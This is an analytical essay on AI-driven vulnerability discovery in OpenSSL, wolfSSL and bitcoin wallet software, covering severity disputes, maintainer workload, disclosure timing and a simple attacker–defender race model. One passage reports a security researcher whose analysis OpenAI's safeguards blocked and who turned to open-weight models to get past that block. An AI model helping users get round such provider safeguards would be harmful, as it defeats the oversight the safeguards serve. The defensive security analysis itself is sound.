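The table sorts 61 flaws from six releases by their main effect. It leaves out the three flaws from September 2025 and April 2026 that AISLE did not find. The last column counts flaws reported by staff of AISLE or Anthropic, or by someone OpenSSL credits as working with an AI company.

| Release | Flaws | Crash, memory or resource problem | Broken cryptographic guarantee | Randomness or key generation | Finder linked to AI |
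|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| January 2026 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| April 2026 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| June 2026 | 18 | 11 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| August 2026 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| September 2026 | 14 | 11 | 3 | 0 | Unknown |
| Total | 61 | 47 | 14 | 0 | At least 32 |

In August, Mraz (2026), in *OpenSSL Security Advisory [25th August 2026]*, credited Filipe Casal of Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, with finding two flaws. Earlier that month, OpenSSL (2026) had credited them with finding another. The three cryptographic flaws of September were timing leaks, a kind of side channel. In November, France's government cybersecurity team listed seven more OpenSSL flaws in two notices, CERT-FR's *Multiples vulnérabilités dans OpenSSL* (2026) and another a week later. The only risk it listed was denial of service (making a program crash or stop responding).

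Of the 32 flaws whose finders were linked to AI, 10 (31%) were cryptographic and 22 were crashes, memory errors or resource problems. The cryptographic share is close to the 27% that Blessing and Specter found in eight libraries before AI review became common. But it varied widely between teams. Three of the 20 flaws AISLE found were cryptographic, compared with seven of the eight that Gaynor reported in April and June. The kinds of flaws an AI review finds seem to depend heavily on what its users ask it to look for.

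Key-generation flaws must be fairly rare among the flaws AI review is finding in OpenSSL. If they made up one in ten, 32 flaws in a row would include none only about 3% of the time. There may be few left to find, because OpenSSL's developers have had good reason to watch its random number generator since the Debian disaster. The reviewers may also have concentrated on code that handles outside input, as many AI tools do. No team has described a review aimed at random numbers, so we can't tell from OpenSSL's record which explanation is right.

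Also, most recent weak keys have not come from OpenSSL. The flaws behind Milk Sad, Ill Bloom and Coldcard were in wallet software or in how it used a general-purpose library, so even a perfect record in OpenSSL would not show that wallets are safe.

### How often finders overlapped

Ten of the 27 flaws disclosed on 9 June and 25 August had more than one reporter. Four people or teams separately reported the CMS forgery flaw between 12 March and 28 May, before OpenSSL released a fix. AISLE reported a memory error in OpenSSL's AES code on 6 January, Anthropic reported the same error 63 days later, and OpenSSL released a fix on 7 April.

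Independent rediscovery of OpenSSL flaws seems to have become much more common. Herr and colleagues found only two rediscoveries among 57 flaws of at least medium severity from 2014 to 2016. In June and August 2026, five of the nine flaws rated Moderate or High had several reporters. More complete crediting of reporters may explain part of the increase.

Two of the eight cryptographic flaws had more than one reporter, compared with eight of the other 19 flaws. These numbers are too small to show a real difference. If there is one, other people are also less likely to find a cryptographic flaw that defenders overlook.

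### Flaws that earlier reviews left behind

AISLE and Anthropic both found flaws in OpenSSL's AES-OCB code, but neither review caught them all. The flaw AISLE found for the January release could leave the end of a message unencrypted and unprotected against tampering, according to OSV's *JLSEC-2026-262* (2026). The ignored-nonce flaw followed in June. In August, OpenSSL fixed a third flaw, which let forged empty messages pass as genuine when a program called EVP_Cipher().

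Billy Brumley of the Rochester Institute of Technology had reported the third flaw on 19 July. It shared a feature with each of two flaws that OpenSSL had published in June. One was in the same function, and the other also skipped a check on empty messages. Brumley may have looked there because of them, though the advisory does not describe how he found the flaw. The teams that found the earlier two had either missed this one or not looked for it.

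SM2, a Chinese signature standard, has a similar history. In September 2025 OpenSSL fixed a timing leak that AISLE had found in SM2 on 64-bit ARM processors. AISLE's *CVE 2025 9231* (2025) explains that OpenSSL rated the leak Moderate because timing measurements over a network might reveal a private key, although AISLE had not attempted this. A year later OpenSSL fixed two more timing leaks in SM2, one also on ARM. Developers who receive a report of one such mistake would benefit from looking for similar ones, especially now that repeating a search costs so little.

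### Anthropic's finds in wolfSSL and Botan

Anthropic's *ANT-2026-SB4PHA43* records a reused nonce that Claude Mythos Preview found in wolfSSL, a library widely used in small devices. The flaw affected connections that used TLS 1.2 with ARIA, a South Korean cipher.

The original code handled ARIA and AES together after encrypting each piece of data. The repair gives ARIA its own code, with a comment that its encryption function keeps no state, so the nonce must always advance. The old code apparently relied on the encryption function to advance the nonce, at least with some build settings. As with Coldcard, someone reading only one part of the code could have thought that the other part did what was needed.

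Claude found this flaw by static analysis, and Anthropic had not reproduced the flaw when it sealed the record. Calif checked the finding, judged it genuine and reported it to wolfSSL, which fixed it. The result is encouraging for AI review because all the systems that Wu and colleagues tested on wolfSSL had missed a reused nonce.

Claude and Calif rated the severity high, while wolfSSL's maintainers rated it medium. The record contains no explanation for the difference, though few connections are likely to use ARIA. The discovery is dated 29 March 2026 in the record, and the report, acknowledgement and patch are all dated 7 May. Anthropic also sealed the record on 7 May, so the dates may not show how quickly wolfSSL responded.

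Claude Mythos found a flaw in how Botan checked certificates, and Vidoc later reproduced the finding with public models. Neither this flaw nor the one in wolfSSL involved key generation.

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic also gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could secure their own software. Organisations that find flaws in private code can fix them without telling anyone, so the public record may leave out much of what the project achieved. Kovacs (2026), in *High-Severity Vulnerabilities Patched in OpenSSL, WolfSSL*, reported about a dozen more wolfSSL fixes in September, including some for high-severity flaws.

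### Disagreements about severity

The same audit can look trivial or alarming depending on whose severity rating is used. AISLE and Anthropic both found the AES memory error, which OpenSSL rated Low because an attacker could exploit it only under narrow conditions. The US National Vulnerability Database rated it 9.1 out of 10, or critical. AISLE's announcement of its April finds listed the 9.1 but not OpenSSL's rating, though Fort's own article gave both.

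The disagreement extends to flaws found without AI. An OpenSSL developer reported a flaw internally in February 2026, and OpenSSL considered it too minor for an immediate release. According to a message below the advisory from OpenSSL (2026) on the project's mailing list, the US database's score led several security scanners to class the flaw as High.

The Hacker News' *OpenSSL Fixes High-Severity DTLS Flaw That Can Leak Heap Memory Unencrypted* (2026) reports that OpenSSL does not use CVSS, the common scoring system, and that outside scores can differ greatly from its own ratings. Organisations that use CVSS also disagree with each other. The Japanese security blogger 面 (2026), in *OpenSSLの脆弱性*, reports that a second flaw in the September release, which OpenSSL rated Moderate, scored 7.5 in the public record and 5.9 at Red Hat.

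OpenSSL's ratings are probably the better guide to practical danger, since its developers know how programs use the library. They rated most of the flaws as minor. Only three of the flaws fixed in the six releases were rated High, one each in January, June and September 2026, and all three were memory errors. January's was the first High-severity flaw since 2022, according to AISLE. Laurent Gaffie of the company Secorizon reported September's, and it is not known whether he used AI.

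### The Bitcoin Red Team

After the Coldcard thefts, volunteers led by Rob Hamilton and a developer known as Calle began a much wider search for flaws in bitcoin software. Hamilton's own AI review of Coldcard had missed the weak seeds. Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitcoin Red Team Finds 85 Critical Flaws Across 390 Open Source Repos* reports that the group had 4,962 findings after 27.5 hours. According to InternetUA's *ШІ знайшов майже 5000 вразливостей у проєктах Bitcoin* (2026), more than nine in ten came from automated scanning.

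| Measure | Number |
|---|---|
| Projects reviewed | 390 |
| Findings | 4,962 |
| Rated critical | 85 |
| Rated high | 635 |
| Reproduced by running code | About 21%, or roughly 1,040 |
| In cryptographic libraries and developer kits | 1,101, about 10% of them serious |
| Projects notified by mid-August | 19 |

The findings are suspected flaws, and the group rated their severity itself. Reproducing a problem is good evidence that the code misbehaves, but does not always show that an attacker could exploit it. About 79% of the findings had not been reproduced. Bitcoin Magazine nevertheless called the 85 critical findings flaws in its headline.

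The figures published in August do not show how many findings developers confirmed, fixed or rejected. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Models Used to Find Flaws in Bitcoin Ecosystem* (2026) reports that some developers had confirmed significant flaws, but gives neither a number nor the projects' names. Only 19 of the 390 projects had been notified, so most developers had not yet had a chance to respond.

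The group has also not published how many findings concerned key generation, although a key-generation flaw prompted its search. This is the most important gap in the evidence from AI audits, because people have lost the most money to weak seeds in wallets. The group has good reason not to name vulnerable wallets while the flaws remain open, but publishing a count would carry less risk. It would also help to know how many of the 390 projects generate keys.

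The search cost little, but checking and writing up its findings would take a lot of work. The group had spent over $40,000 on AI models, which the charity OpenSats paid for. That is about $100 per project, or $56 for each finding rated high or critical. Villa and colleagues needed two to five hours to check and write up each flaw. At that rate, the 720 high or critical findings alone would take 1,440 to 3,600 hours, or between nine months and two years of full-time work for one person.

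Hamilton said the group's software could detect that something was wrong but lack the context to identify the problem, and that engineers who knew the subject got better results from it. He planned to release the software so that companies could run it on their private code, which outside reviewers cannot access.

OpenAI and Anthropic restricted the use of their models for security research, which hindered the group's defensive work. At first the group relied mostly on Chinese open-weight models instead, including Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2. It later gained access to OpenAI's GPT Sol and apparently to Anthropic's Fable.

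### The workload for maintainers

Maintainers have to read every report, including the false ones. In January 2026 the developers of curl, a widely used file-transfer program, ended the project's bug bounty because worthless reports, many of them written with AI, were taking up too much of their time. The bounty had given people a reason to submit any report that might earn money, even if they couldn't tell whether it was correct.

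AI reviewers have since sent curl valid reports as well. AISLE announced in September that it had found six flaws in curl after OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems found none, and that the maintainers had patched all six. AISLE has a product to sell, which is a reason for caution about its claim about rivals, but the patches show that its reports were useful. Handling a valid report also takes work, because someone has to confirm the flaw, repair it in every supported version and write an advisory.

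OpenSSL disclosed at least 70 flaws between January and November 2026. Its developers also had to match duplicate reports, such as four about a single crash in the June release. The ignored nonce in AES-OCB took 54 days from report to repair, and the slowest repair in that release took 130 days. Advisories list only valid reports, so they don't show how many invalid ones the developers had to reject.

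Some of those who report flaws reduce this burden by also supplying a fix. AISLE did so for half the flaws it found, Gaynor helped write two of the June fixes, and Casal's work with OpenAI produced one in August. OpenSSL still has to review each fix carefully, since a mistake in it would reach everyone who installs the update.

The Hacker News reports that public support for OpenSSL 3.0 ended on 7 September 2026, and that fixes for it and two older versions now go only to paying customers. The September flaw affected all three versions, so people who run them without a support contract cannot download an official fix, even though the flaw is public.

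Smaller projects have fewer people to deal with a sudden rush of reports. Calle said that bitcoin projects differed widely in how quickly they responded, and warned against relying on software that nobody maintains. The exchange service Boltz paused its operations to catch up with hacking attempts that used AI. In October, Bitcoin Core's developers adopted a separate procedure, with faster releases and less secrecy, for flaws that others could easily find with a language model, according to AiSeek's *Bitcoin Core Alters Bug Disclosure Policy as AI Audits Surface 4,962 Findings* (2026).

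## Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Attackers can run the same AI reviews as maintainers, so cheaper reviews help both. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, describes the net advantage as "not predetermined" and says policy can influence it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists access to models among the choices that will affect it. Both cover cyberattacks in general, and several of the usual arguments change when the flaw is in key generation.

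### The case for defenders

Developers can review their code before they release it. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, counts this among the defenders' advantages and adds: "There are far more defenders than attackers and we have far more GPUs" (the chips that run AI models). But AI also produces more code to review. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites a forecast by the researcher Andrew Lohn that AI will bring "a larger number of more complex products to defend".

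Early review is more useful for key generation than for most other code. If a developer catches a weak seed before release, no customer has to replace a weak key. But the developer has to review the whole build, including code from other projects, and no published test has measured how well models review a whole build.

Another argument is that old flaws will run out. *The zero-days are numbered*, from Firefox's maker Mozilla, says, "The defects are finite." Firefox 148 included fixes for 22 security flaws found with Claude Opus 4.6, and Firefox 150 fixed 271 found with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla argued that flaws machines could not find have favored attackers, because an attacker can spend months of expert work on a single one. If machines can find them all cheaply, that advantage shrinks.

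In the same figures, a stronger model found many more flaws two versions later, so a clean result from one model doesn't mean the next will find nothing. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) expects the rise in disclosed flaws to take a long time to level off.

Finding every flaw in key generation looks feasible within one product, since only a small part of the code makes keys, but there are many products to check. Bitcoin Red Team volunteers had scanned 501 projects by 8 August and had 7,958 findings, 1,280 of them rated high or critical, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *Chinese AI Beats Restricted OpenAI and Anthropic Cybersecurity Models, Bitcoin Industry Warns*. Calle, one of the group's leaders, said it had completed a basic scan of nearly all open-source bitcoin software and that few easy finds remained. That is encouraging, but Hamilton's earlier scan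 of Coldcard had also seemed thorough, and the group could not scan closed-source wallets.

Early access to a new model can give defenders a head start, and the best evidence of its effect comes from Project Glasswing. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 large US organisations that had Claude Mythos Preview with 267 Chinese firms that could not use it. The 13 organisations disclosed about 2.2 times as many flaws as the comparison predicted, or roughly 36 more per organisation each month. The number their own staff found rose from about 4 to 32 a month.

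The increase by the end of May was only about 40% when compared with 26 large firms outside China, and it was less certain statistically. Those firms may have had better AI tools than the Chinese ones, and the period was shorter. The true benefit of early access could therefore be much less than a doubling.

Mosk also counted "complex weaknesses", such as weak cryptography and missing permission checks, which no automatic test can confirm. Disclosures of these flaws roughly doubled, so the model was finding more than crashes. However, the study doesn't count key-generation flaws separately or cover whether users installed the fixes.

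A maintainer who fixes a flaw fixes it for everyone. The security specialist Bruce Schneier wrote in CSO's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026) that defenders can patch a flaw and "deny it to attackers forever". He added in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) that this depends on getting the patches to users quickly.

Repairing flaws may prove harder than finding them. In a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, one AI system found 77% of the planted flaws and patched 61%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that the bottleneck is moving to checking reports and releasing fixes, especially in open-source projects. Mosk found no slowdown of this kind for disclosed flaws. But Anthropic reported that its partners had found more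 than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month. Many of the flaws the partners found may therefore still have been waiting for repair.

Schneier's argument is only half right for key generation, because fixing a flawed generator protects new keys but not old ones. CryptoJS had replaced its weak generator six years before the Ill Bloom thefts.

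### The case for attackers

Defenders have to fix every serious flaw, while attackers "only need to find one chink in the armor", as Mozilla put it. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* gives the usual counterargument, that most attacks take several steps and someone may notice any of them. A thief who works out keys offline, as Coinkite says happened to its customers, avoids most of those steps, so the owner may get no warning before the theft.

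The saying that attackers need only one flaw while defenders must fix them all overstates the attacker's advantage. A weak key generator exposes only the products that use it, and many keys protect nothing a thief could easily sell. But one flaw in a popular cryptocurrency wallet can be enough for a thief to steal a fortune.

Attackers also gain because they need less expertise. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* warned that AI could give average criminals "an outsized advantage". According to PYMNTS's *AI Collapses Exploit Window in Crypto Wallet Hack*, "Financial security has long depended partly on the cost of discovery." Saxe replies that skilled attackers could already break into any organisation they chose, so AI helps them less than it helps defenders. That reply is weaker for wallets, because thieves who can break into a company may not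 know how to recognise a faulty random number generator, and AI may give them that skill.

In Trezor's *Lessons from the Coldcard incident*, Andrew Kozlik, head of research at a competitor of Coinkite, pointed out that companies commission audits occasionally, while attackers study the same code continuously. Cheap AI review could remove much of the attackers' advantage by letting a small company check every change, but the company would still have to keep running the checks and reading the results year after year.

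Keeping source code private does not reliably protect key generation, since the Ill Bloom wallets included closed-source apps. Schneier expects open-source software to attract the most attacks because flaws are easier to find there, but he also expects AI to become good enough to find flaws in finished products without their source. Kozlik argued that secrecy mostly deters honest reviewers, who, unlike thieves, have little reason to spend weeks reconstructing a product's code.

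The best argument that attackers gain more is that updates do not repair old keys. As Kozlik wrote of Coldcard, "the flaw follows the wallet backup (recovery seed), not the device." A browser maker can install a fix on most of its users' computers without their help, but a wallet owner has to create a new seed and move the money. The best reply is that a completed migration protects the money from that flaw permanently, because a thief who finds the flaw later gets nothing from the empty wallet.

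Disclosure also attracts imitators. Bitcoin Optech told readers to assume that attackers were already exploiting the Coldcard flaw, because developers had reproduced it quickly. More waves of theft followed, and by mid-August Galaxy had identified 190 victims, according to The Block's *Coldcard exploiter moves 45% of funds stolen from 'Wave 3' attacks* (2026).

Mosk's data are more reassuring about software in general. The 13 Glasswing organisations disclosed far more flaws, and researchers published correspondingly more code showing how to exploit them. But the number of flaws that attackers were known to have used within three months stayed at about 6.5 a month across the group. The estimate is imprecise, but it suggests that attackers have limited time and choose the most profitable flaws. Wallet flaws are likely to be among these, since a thief can automate the search for weak wallets.

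Abandoned software has nobody to fix it. Schneier noted that much old software has "no dedicated security team to update it", and Calle advised people to treat unmaintained bitcoin software as probably broken. This often matters little because few people use such programs. The Linux kernel's guide to reporting flaws, *Security bugs*, tells reporters not to bother maintainers with unimportant problems in files that no longer seem to be used.

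Wallets are an exception, because a seed can hold money long after its owner has deleted the app. RRWallet and Milo shut down before the public learned about Ill Bloom, so neither company can email its former customers, though volunteers can still publish a warning.

### A simple model of the race

The model below is an illustration. Its numbers are round figures chosen to show how the parts interact, not estimates from real flaws.

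Suppose attackers and defenders search independently for a particular flaw and find it at average rates of a and d per year, respectively. Defenders announce the flaw as soon as they find it, and the owners then take time M to complete their migration.

The chance that defenders find the flaw first is d/(a+d). Attackers then continue to search at the same rate, and the chance that they fail throughout the migration is e^(−aM). The keys are safe only if both things happen:

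P(migration finishes first) = d/(a+d) × e^(−aM)

If a and d are both 0.2, each side would take five years on average to find the flaw by itself. With a one-year migration, the chance of safety is 0.5 × e^(−0.2), or about 41%, so attackers have about a 59% chance of finding the flaw before the migration ends.

| Case | a | d | M | Attackers find it in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 year | 59% |
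| Both sides search ten times faster | 2 | 2 | 1 year | 93% |
| Both search faster, and migration is ten times faster | 2 | 2 | 5 weeks | 59% |
| Only defenders search faster | 0.2 | 2 | 1 year | 26% |
| Only defenders search faster, and migration is faster too | 0.2 | 2 | 5 weeks | 11% |
| Only attackers search faster | 2 | 0.2 | 1 year | 99% |

If AI speeds up both sides equally, attackers gain unless owners also replace their keys faster. Defenders cannot make up for slow migration by searching harder. With a = 2 and M = 1 year, attackers would succeed about 86% of the time even if defenders found every flaw on the day of its release. Even with fast migration, attackers will find about half of the flaws first if both sides search equally fast.

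The formula leaves out keys that go out of use before anyone finds the flaw, for example because the owner has spent the money. If owners retire keys at a rate of r, the chance that attackers find the flaw while a given key is still in use becomes

[a + d × a/(a+r) × (1 − e^(−(a+r)M))] / (a+d+r)

With r = 0.2, the starting figure improves from 59% to 39%. If both sides then search ten times faster, it rises to 86%, and making migration ten times faster as well lowers it only to 56%. Faster searching exposes keys that would otherwise have gone out of use before anyone found the flaw. The exception is encryption keys for old messages that an eavesdropper has recorded, because those keys are worth guessing even after their owners stop using them.

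The formula also assumes that an announcement does not help attackers. If it raises their rate from 0.2 to 2 by showing them where to look, their chance of succeeding in time is 93% again, even though neither side's original search got faster.

An owner who moves early can face much less risk than average. If attackers work at a rate of 2 per year after the announcement, an owner who takes a week to move faces a risk of about 4% before moving, while one who takes a year faces about 86%.

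Review before release changes the result more fundamentally, because it removes flaws before attackers can exploit them. Suppose both sides search ten times faster and migration still takes a year. Attackers would then get 93% of new key-generation flaws that reach release, up from about 59% at the starting point. If developers caught about 37% of these flaws before release, attackers would get 93% of the remaining 63%, which is again about 59% of the total. Review before release would not fix flaws already in use.

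*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* summarises a 2019 analysis by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who found that when both sides invest more, attackers tend to gain at first and defenders later. This may explain why short-term and long-term forecasts differ. In key generation, greater effort would first expose the backlog of old flaws while weak keys were still in use. Once developers had repaired most of those flaws and were catching most new ones before release, attackers would gain little from further searching.

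### Who gets the strongest models

Since defenders gain most when only they speed up, AI companies have tried giving them new models first. After Glasswing, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber only to vetted defenders, including Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks. In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O'Shei (2026) called this a practical response but warned that it would leave out independent maintainers, whose projects the vetted companies depend on.

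Bitcoin developers made a similar complaint in August. Hamilton said that OpenAI's safeguards had blocked him from analysing software whose flaws he had already reported privately. He announced he would return to Chinese open-weight models and wrote, "Black hats will not hit these issues. The white hats will." Black hats are criminal hackers, and white hats work with the owners' permission or report what they find. Days later Hamilton gained access to a special OpenAI security model, which blocked him again within 19 minutes.

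On 10 August the Bitcoin Policy Institute published an open letter, signed by more than 70 organisations, asking AI companies for early access, computing power and secure places to review code. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* distinguishes between access for governments, independent evaluators and defenders. The Red Team's experience shows that defenders should be divided further, because a large vendor can sign a contract and pass checks more easily than a volunteer who reviews other people's wallets.

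The complaints show that restrictions delayed defensive work, but not whether the restricted models would have found more weak key generators or how much the same restrictions hindered thieves. Companies also have difficulty telling volunteers from thieves, since a request to search someone else's wallet code for weak seeds looks much the same from either.

Saxe favours wide access with monitoring, because attackers are unlikely to rely on models whose owners watch for abuse and can cut off their access. He notes that open-weight models are only a few months behind. Mosk cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which two Chinese models performed about as well on cyber tasks as US models released four to seven months earlier. Restrictions can therefore give defenders some extra time, but probably not years. Security experts quoted in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber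 defenders* (2026) worried that companies afraid of punishment might remove abilities that defenders already use.

In the race model's rough estimate, a six-month head start helps defenders far more when owners can replace their keys before it ends. If defenders search at the faster rate from the beginning and attackers reach that rate six months later, the attackers' chance of winning falls from 93% to 83% with a one-year migration, and from 59% to about 28% with a five-week migration.

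Some of the benefit may also reach software whose makers have no early access. Mosk estimates that after Glasswing began, outside researchers who had specialised in the participating organisations' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about 2.5 times as many in other non-Chinese software. Part of the decline may have begun before the launch. If the shift is real, giving large companies early access also frees experienced researchers to examine neglected products, which could include wallets.

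### When to disclose

An embargo is an agreement to keep a flaw secret while developers prepare a fix. It works best when nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime, but AI has made it more likely that someone else will find a flaw in Linux. Greg KH wrote that different groups were reporting the same kernel flaws within the few days it took to add a fix (*Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, 2026). Another kernel developer, Willy Tarreau, wrote that "Embargoes now play against security" because users remain exposed while developers wait (quoted in Allard, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, 2026).

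Under the Linux rules, flaws found with AI cannot be kept secret, but finders should not publish the code that triggers them. Maintainers can request it privately. For flaws that are still secret, the developers may delay releasing a finished fix by up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases.

These disclosure rules suit a flaw that an update removes. When a flaw has produced weak keys, owners must move their funds to new ones. They cannot do so until someone tells them, but publication gives imitators information before most owners have moved. Withholding the technical details delays attackers only briefly if the repaired source code is public. Wallet projects attract fewer reviewers than Linux, so someone else may be less likely to find the flaw during a short embargo.

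A brief embargo could still help if the vendor uses it to shorten the migration. The vendor could prepare repaired software, instructions, and a way for owners to check whether their keys are affected, then publish everything together. There is little reason to wait if thieves are already using the flaw, as they were with Coldcard and Milk Sad.

### Replacing keys faster and surviving one mistake

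In the model, faster migration gives better results in every case, but more than a quarter of the web servers with weak Debian keys still had them almost six months after the announcement. Website operators could replace keys automatically and often. Wallet owners have to do more themselves, so it helps to practise. In the discussion of Seed Cat in *Towards New Self-Custody Best Practices*, a participant called Anzus suggested that people practise restoring a wallet before they put much money in it. That should make them less afraid to move to a new seed in an emergency.

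A wallet can also protect its seed against one faulty generator by combining two independent values. If it combines them properly, the result is unpredictable as long as either value is. Trezor's wallets take one value from the device and one from the owner's computer. The device first commits to its value by sending a kind of sealed copy, so it cannot change the value later. A program on the computer then checks that the wallet used both values.

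This check addresses the mistake in Coldcard, where good sources existed but the code bypassed them. Trezor has a commercial interest in the comparison, but the principle does not depend on its products. The protection can still fail if the device's generator is weak and malware has also taken over the computer. It also does not protect seeds people have already made with other wallets.

Seed Cat proposed that people draw 11 of the 12 words in a recovery phrase at random from a bag of all 2,048 possible words. Each word has 11 bits of entropy, so the 11 words have about 121 bits, regardless of the wallet's random number generator. Each payment would then need approval from two devices that come from different makers and share no cryptographic code.

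If each maker had a 5% chance of having a hidden key-generation flaw, and the flaws were independent, both devices would be weak in only one case in 400. Seed Cat wanted the devices to use separate code because a shared library could make both fail together. Other participants thought no single arrangement would suit everyone. Anzus pointed out that two devices mean more backups and more ways for an inexperienced owner to get locked out, and suggested simpler arrangements for small amounts.
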